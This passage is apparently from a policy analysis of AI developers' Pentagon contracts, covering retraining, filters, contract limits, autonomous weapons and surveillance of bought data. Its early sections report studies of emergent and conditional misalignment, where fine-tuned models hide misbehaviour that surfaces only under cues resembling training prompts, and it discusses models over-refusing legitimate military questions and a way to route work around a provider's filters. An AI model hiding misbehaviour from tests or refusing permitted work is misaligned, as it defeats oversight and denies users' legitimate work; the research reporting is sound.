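Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had only 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem and used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated:

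shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaved in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards would have a shift of 0.5, because its rate rose halfway from 20% to 100%. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral's score may be inflated, because the fine-tuning also made the model less capable. Qwen's score may be near zero because the fine-tuning method could reach only some components of its unusual design.

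For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no shift, so the problem seems to come from the content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

This is reassuring for a developer that teaches a model to analyse secret documents accurately, since those examples resemble the good answers more than the bad ones. The effect of teaching a model to help with cyberattacks is less clear. The code would be harmful to someone, but the user would have asked for it openly and might have legal authority to use it.

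#### Misalignment that tests can miss

Another experiment is closer to that case. Betley's group had trained models on insecure code that users requested for educational purposes, and at first found no emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. The legitimate reason for the request had kept the misalignment from showing up in the standard test, but had not eliminated it.

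Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly safe on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was told to format them as text inside a piece of computer code. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 31.2%.

The same paper casts doubt on whether a few hundred good examples can repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues gave their models up to 10,000, but the models could still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

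### What carries over to the government variants

None of these studies tested a government variant, and no published study of one appears to exist. The refusal rates are most applicable to products that are probably the commercial model running on other computers, such as Gemini on GenAI.mil. Even in those products, the system prompt, filters or model version may differ from those the researchers tested. We can learn little about Claude Gov from the rates, except what kind of refusals Anthropic was trying to reduce.

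The fine-tuning experiments apply less well to government versions. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA, which saves computing power by training only a small set of added weights, as did Domingues and colleagues. A developer can change a model at any stage of its training and test it repeatedly. Both teams also chose training data they expected to cause trouble. A developer with a reputation to protect would try to avoid such data, though it might not recognise all of it.

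The studies raise the possibility that Claude Gov became less safe in areas unrelated to classified work, and that tests using only ordinary civilian prompts would not reveal this.

### Precision, detection and reversal

In theory, a contract is the most precise of the three tools because it can name one agency and one purpose, and it has no side effects on the model. But the developer would struggle to detect a breach on an isolated network.

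A filter is precise enough for many purposes, since its operator can loosen it for one subject or one group of users. The main side effect is that harmful requests on that subject get through as well as legitimate ones. If the filter returns blank responses, a customer can detect a change by sending the same prompts before and after it. The developer knows the settings if it runs the filter itself, as OpenAI says it does for the Pentagon, but may lose track of them once a contractor takes over. Whoever controls the filter can easily restore the old settings.

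Retraining is the least precise of the three changes. The developer chooses the examples, but the model may generalise from them in unplanned ways, and the effects vary between models. The customer can compare the new model with the old one, but a standard test may miss a change. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code averaged zero misaligned answers to the eight questions most researchers use, but gave discriminatory answers more often than before.

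The Pentagon's realistic test prompts may help, because they probably resemble Anthropic's retraining material more than a public benchmark does. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that prompts resembling a model's training material are most likely to expose hidden misbehaviour. The Pentagon would also need to test Claude Gov on unrelated subjects, because users may ask it for medical or personal advice.

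The reliable way to undo retraining is to reinstall the earlier model, provided someone has kept an approved copy. More fine-tuning might only hide the problem. On a classified network, Anthropic would need the customer's help to do either.

### The case for and against retraining

The best argument for retraining is that a model with only its filters and terms changed still fails too often in legitimate work. If the veterans' questions are a fair sample of the difficult ones, most commercial models would still refuse to answer them most of the time, even for a soldier with permission to ask and no filter. Johns and colleagues add that even rare refusals matter when they concentrate in serious situations, such as questions about when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Someone who needs the rule quickly would have to manage without the tool.

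Staff who expect a refusal may also describe their task misleadingly to get an answer, or switch to a less secure tool that complies. A retrained model that accepts honest requests would remove that temptation, and the customer's logs would then be a more accurate record of what people use it for.

The main argument against retraining a model to refuse less is that the change applies to everyone who uses that copy. The model cannot verify whether the person typing is an analyst studying a missile or an employee with a grudge. A filter can apply different rules to their accounts, but retraining changes the weights they share. Anyone who stole the weights would also get a model that refuses less. That may matter less than misuse by insiders, since anyone able to steal and run such a model might also be able to retrain it.

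How much this matters depends on the number of users. Developers already give permissive models to small, trusted groups. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave American and British government testers a range of models, from completely unprotected versions to ones with full safeguards, including some helpful-only variants. The testers used them to find weaknesses and measure harmful capabilities, a narrower purpose than military work.

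A classified network has more users than a testing team, but those users have security clearances and the agency can log what they do. GenAI.mil serves the Pentagon's general workforce, most of whom presumably don't need help with missile ranges. The case for retraining is strongest for a small group of intelligence analysts and weakest for a platform as large as GenAI.mil, where keeping the model's own limits may be worth a few refused questions.

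A developer could also retrain the model and keep a second check. Johns and colleagues propose a separate program that compares a model's answers with military rules and passes doubtful cases to a person. A commander would still face some delay, but an analyst with an ordinary question about a secret document would get an answer at once.

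## What each agreement still prohibited, and who could enforce it

By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose on classified networks. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon was phasing out Claude along with Anthropic's older terms. None of the four contracts is public in full, so a comparison has to combine court findings, clauses that a developer chose to publish, and press reports.

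In the table below, "published" means the developer or a court disclosed the term, and "reported" means it comes from the press. "Unknown" means the contract may or may not contain a limit.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden (published) | Intentional domestic surveillance forbidden, including with bought data (published) | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight (reported) | Allowed if lawful (reported); specific limits unknown |
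| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden (published) | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control (published) | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight (reported) | Allowed if lawful (reported); specific limits unknown |
| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed (published) | Allowed if lawful (published); specific limits unknown | Allowed if lawful (reported); specific limits unknown | Allowed if lawful (reported); specific limits unknown |
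| Weapons design | Unknown | Allowed if lawful (published); specific limits unknown | Allowed if lawful (reported); specific limits unknown | Allowed if lawful (reported); specific limits unknown |

The Anthropic column follows the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the OpenAI column follows the extracts that OpenAI posted. The Google column relies on The Information's account. Reuters said in a story published in The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify that account. The full details of Google's contract are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so they may stay unconfirmed for a long time.

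There is least evidence about cyber operations and weapons design. An authorised cyberattack and the design of a new missile are both lawful purposes, so OpenAI, Google and xAI probably allow them. OpenAI may still restrict such work through its filters. It describes its safeguards as covering its three red lines, or "these principles and others", but does not name the others. An officer could therefore be permitted to ask for help with a warhead and still have the answer blocked.

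### Forbidden, not intended, or merely unlawful

Anthropic's two prohibitions applied even to lawful uses. A lawful mass surveillance programme would still have violated the terms, so the prohibitions were incompatible with an "any lawful use" clause.

Google's reported wording is weaker. The parties agree only that mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons are uses for which Google's AI is "not intended", and that the Pentagon "should not" put it to them. This states an expectation, and Bullock, the lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, reads it as not binding the Pentagon at all. In a court dispute, a judge might still use the sentence to interpret other parts of the contract, but Google could hardly rely on that.

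The sentence on surveillance and weapons in Google's agreement with the Pentagon ends with "without appropriate human oversight and control". Most readers would apply this condition only to weapons, but grammatically it can also apply to surveillance. On that reading, Google and the Pentagon agreed only that mass surveillance of Americans should not run unsupervised. Google's public statement, as quoted by Axios, is ambiguous in the same way because it lists the two uses in the same order and ends with the condition.

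Google's wording goes further than OpenAI's in one respect, because it expressly includes target selection. OpenAI's clause would let a model draw up a list of targets for an officer to approve. Under Google's, that would be allowed only if the officer's approval counted as appropriate oversight.

Some of OpenAI's clauses forbid only what the law already forbids. For example, the Pentagon may not use the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act generally keeps the armed forces out of civilian policing. If Congress added an exception to the act, the clause as written would allow it too. Similarly, the weapons clause applies only where some other rule requires human control.

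Such a clause still has some value for a supplier because it makes an illegal use a breach of contract as well as a matter between the government and the courts. OpenAI, for example, could then end its agreement. But the clause does not protect the supplier against harmful uses that the law permits, and it offers less protection whenever the government relaxes a rule. OpenAI says its contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, but outside lawyers dispute this.

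### What the rules require of autonomous weapons

The main rule behind these weapons clauses is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, last revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and sets up a review process for autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has never had a clear definition. A commander who approves every target and one who approves only the launch of a drone swarm that then picks its own targets could both claim to have used appropriate judgment.

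Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the term "autonomous weapons" also has no agreed meaning. Amodei applies "fully autonomous" to weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of targets and the attack. He considers partly autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. A weapon whose operator could stop it but never has time to would be hard to classify under his definition.

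Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to address that problem with a "five-second rule". According to Axios, the group argues that an operator who doesn't get at least a few seconds to think will become a rubber stamp. Five seconds is not long to assess a target, but a numerical rule would be easier to check than "appropriate".

The directive may soon change. On 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked Emil Michael whether it was keeping pace with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's programme for fielding large numbers of drones. The Pentagon had asked to raise the group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Michael replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His example was a space-based interceptor that would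 have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, and he said he expected the policy to change more often.

Michael's examples are defensive, and few people would insist on lengthy deliberation during a missile attack. But revising the directive would also affect the suppliers' contracts. If the new directive required human control in fewer cases, OpenAI's weapons clause might prohibit less, depending on whether the contract keeps the old rules in force. Google's "appropriate" oversight could also become looser, since the Pentagon would presumably use its own policy to decide what is appropriate. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December.

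Congress could remove the Pentagon's discretion over the policy by making it law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would do this. The draft would require appropriate human judgment and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control if it failed, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

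The draft would also forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the Arms Control Association says the draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them. The draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

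None of this was law by mid-November. The House had passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, but the Senate had voted not to begin debate on the committee's draft, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two chambers were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact one before 3 January 2027, the bills expire and work starts again under a Democratic majority. The bill was apparently still unfinished in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the Pentagon was then planning to work with Congress on powers for a new autonomous-warfare command.

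### What the rules allow with Americans' data

Surveillance law depends heavily on how the government obtains the information. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant to search an American's private papers or messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 adds rules for spying inside the United States. OpenAI's contract cites both, among other laws.

One large exception is Section 702 of FISA, which lets the government collect the electronic communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages with Americans. Members of Congress from both parties have tried for years, without success, to require a warrant before officials search that material for information about an American, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*.

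Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection was expected to continue until March 2027 because a court had already certified the programme for a year. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley warned of lawsuits over whether that certification was enough. A contract that permits "any lawful use" is subject to the same uncertainty. If a judge ruled that the collection had become illegal, the contract would no longer permit using an AI model to carry it out, even if its wording stayed the same.

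The government can get around most of these rules by buying data. According to Amodei, it can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He also says that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns and that members of both parties object to the practice. Amodei was arguing his company's case, but Samir Jain, the civil-liberties lawyer who criticised OpenAI's contract, also says that bulk purchases are legal. OpenAI and the Pentagon evidently thought the practice real enough to add language about bought data to their agreement.

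### Buying records on millions of Americans

Suppose a Pentagon office lawfully buys the location histories and browsing records of several million Americans. The office wants a model to match the two datasets and list everyone who has driven past a military base and read extremist websites. An analyst will review the list before anyone acts on it.

As far as outsiders know, xAI's terms require only that the project be lawful. The lawful purchase does not guarantee this, because the office might later use the list illegally, for instance to punish people for their political opinions. But if the Pentagon's lawyers approved the project, nothing in the known terms would block it.

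Google's reported terms would probably also allow the office to match records on millions of people. This sounds like mass surveillance, but the office could argue that having an analyst review the results is "appropriate human oversight". The contract may define that phrase, but no definition has been reported. Even if the analyst merely clicked through the list, the office would have done something it "should not" do under the terms, which may not be a breach.

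OpenAI's terms have been much stricter here since the March amendment, which forbids deliberately tracking Americans with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". That closely describes this project.

The office would have to look for gaps in the wording. It might claim that the data is not "identifiable", because brokers often sell location records under a device number instead of a name. That argument would be weak if the office wanted a list of people, since a phone that spends every night at one address usually belongs to someone who lives there. It would be stronger if the office asked only how many phones near each base had visited such sites. Counting phones may not amount to "tracking" or "monitoring" anybody, and the published clauses do not define either word.

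Anthropic would have regarded the project as forbidden. Amodei warned of a nearly identical case when he wrote that AI can assemble scattered data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". But the terms disclosed in court refer only to "mass surveillance of Americans", and the Pentagon might not have agreed that this covered the project.

OpenAI's account of its own talks may explain how Pentagon officials could deny any interest in mass surveillance while refusing to sign a ban on it. OpenAI came away with the impression that the Pentagon "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal". If the Pentagon uses the phrase that way, it would not count any lawful project as mass domestic surveillance, however many people the project covers. Amodei's concern is that some mass surveillance is legal. Pentagon officials may therefore have thought that Anthropic's ban would prohibit much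 more than the surveillance they had denied any interest in.

### Detecting and stopping a breach

Anthropic would probably never have learned of the project, because its terms were purely contractual and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. If a whistle-blower had told Anthropic, it could have complained, taken legal action or withheld the next version of the model, but it could not have stopped the office from using the copy already installed.

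OpenAI claims to be in a better position to enforce its terms because it runs the filters itself. Sending millions of records through a model in its cloud would create heavy traffic that OpenAI's cleared staff might notice. OpenAI could then threaten to end the contract. That threat is stronger for a cloud service than for an installed model, because a customer that loses the service should also lose access to the model. OpenAI has not explained how quickly a customer would lose access during a military operation.

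The office could easily avoid attention, though, by asking the model to write a program that matches two tables, then running the program on its own computers. The records would never pass through OpenAI's filters, and the request would look like a routine programming task. The contract would still forbid this use of the system, but OpenAI would have little chance of detecting it. The office might not intend to hide anything, since splitting the work this way is normal for a large data set.

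OpenAI also expects to join a working group where AI companies, cloud providers and Pentagon officials will discuss privacy and new capabilities. A company could raise the bought-data problem there, but OpenAI describes the group as a forum for dialogue and doesn't claim it will have any power over contracts.

Google reportedly gave up much of the control that OpenAI says it kept. If one of Gemini's filters blocked the matching, the Pentagon could ask Google to help adjust it. The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to the text in The Jerusalem Post. Because that clause covers only lawful decisions, Google has some room to object to an illegal operation, but it would first have to find out about the operation and show that it was illegal. It is not known whether Google could end the contract over misuse, or whether xAI has any means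 of enforcement.

The Americans whose information is in the data are even less able to enforce the contract. They are not parties to it, so they could not normally sue over a breach, and they would have no reason to know that the list existed.

Congress is better placed to find out. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee from January, has said his party's top priority on the committee will be overseeing the Pentagon. Greenberg Traurig lists "examining contracts and other financial support awarded to private companies" among his oversight topics. A committee chair can demand documents that the Pentagon has so far withheld from individual senators, though he may have to read the classified ones in private.

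Both versions of the defence bill would also make the Pentagon keep records of AI incidents. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a House programme to identify, track and fix problems with the department's AI. The Senate committee's version would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records would be useful after a drone attacked the wrong vehicle, but they would probably not include the surveillance project, because the model would have done what the office wanted.

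### Who should set the limits

The case for letting government set the limits is based on accountability. In the posts that began the ban on Anthropic, Trump wrote that decisions about fighting wars belong to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the future of the armed forces. The posts were abusive, but the argument does not depend on their tone. Only a few companies make frontier models. If each wrote its own rules of war, what soldiers could do would depend on which company supplied their model, and a company with different politics could refuse to help defend an ally as easily as Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance.

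Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that Anthropic has never objected to any particular operation, and he acknowledges that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence.

The argument from accountability is less convincing as a defence of "any lawful use" in its present form. Voters elect Congress as well as the president, and Congress has not yet written most of the rules the clause relies on. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive requiring human judgment, and the president can rewrite Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence collection. So in practice the clause lets the customer set many of its own limits. Someone who thinks elected representatives should decide has good reason to want a statute, and could reasonably accept a supplier's restrictions until there is one.

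Anthropic replies that a supplier may decline uses its product cannot safely perform. Suppliers in other industries ordinarily do this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, language models can produce responses that diverge from their developers' goals, and the risk rises when they act with little or no supervision. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but Amodei says the Pentagon did not accept.

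The reliability argument seems sound for weapons. The Pentagon could answer that a warning would be enough. Anthropic could have published its test results, disclaimed responsibility and let commanders judge the risk, just as a parachute maker prints a maximum load and lets the Army decide whether to exceed it in an emergency. But the people most at risk from an unreliable autonomous weapon include civilians who never agreed to take that risk, so Anthropic can reasonably refuse to supply the model for it.

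The reliability argument is weaker for surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's training and testing of Claude gave it reason to think the model was unsafe for mass surveillance of Americans, and that Claude might collect more than its user intended. But a better model could fix that problem, and the surveillance would then be more effective. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic gives reliability as a reason only for the weapons ban, and opposes mass domestic surveillance as "a violation of fundamental rights". That is a moral and constitutional judgement, on which an AI company has no special expertise. The company can still refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers wrong, and the Pentagon can buy from another supplier.

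Such a refusal gives a company less power when the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers. Several others were willing to accept the lawful-use clause, so Anthropic could not have prevented the Pentagon from doing anything for long. If all the leading developers insisted on the same prohibition, they would together be making national policy without a vote. OpenAI took a small step in that direction when it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but judging by the reported wording, Google got weaker terms.

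A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and a new defence secretary could not repeal it. The Senate committee's draft would be a real start on weapons, but the Arms Control Association found it less specific on domestic surveillance than the other proposals from Democratic senators. Even if the draft passes, whether an office can use AI to analyse millions of bought records may still depend on which company's model it uses.
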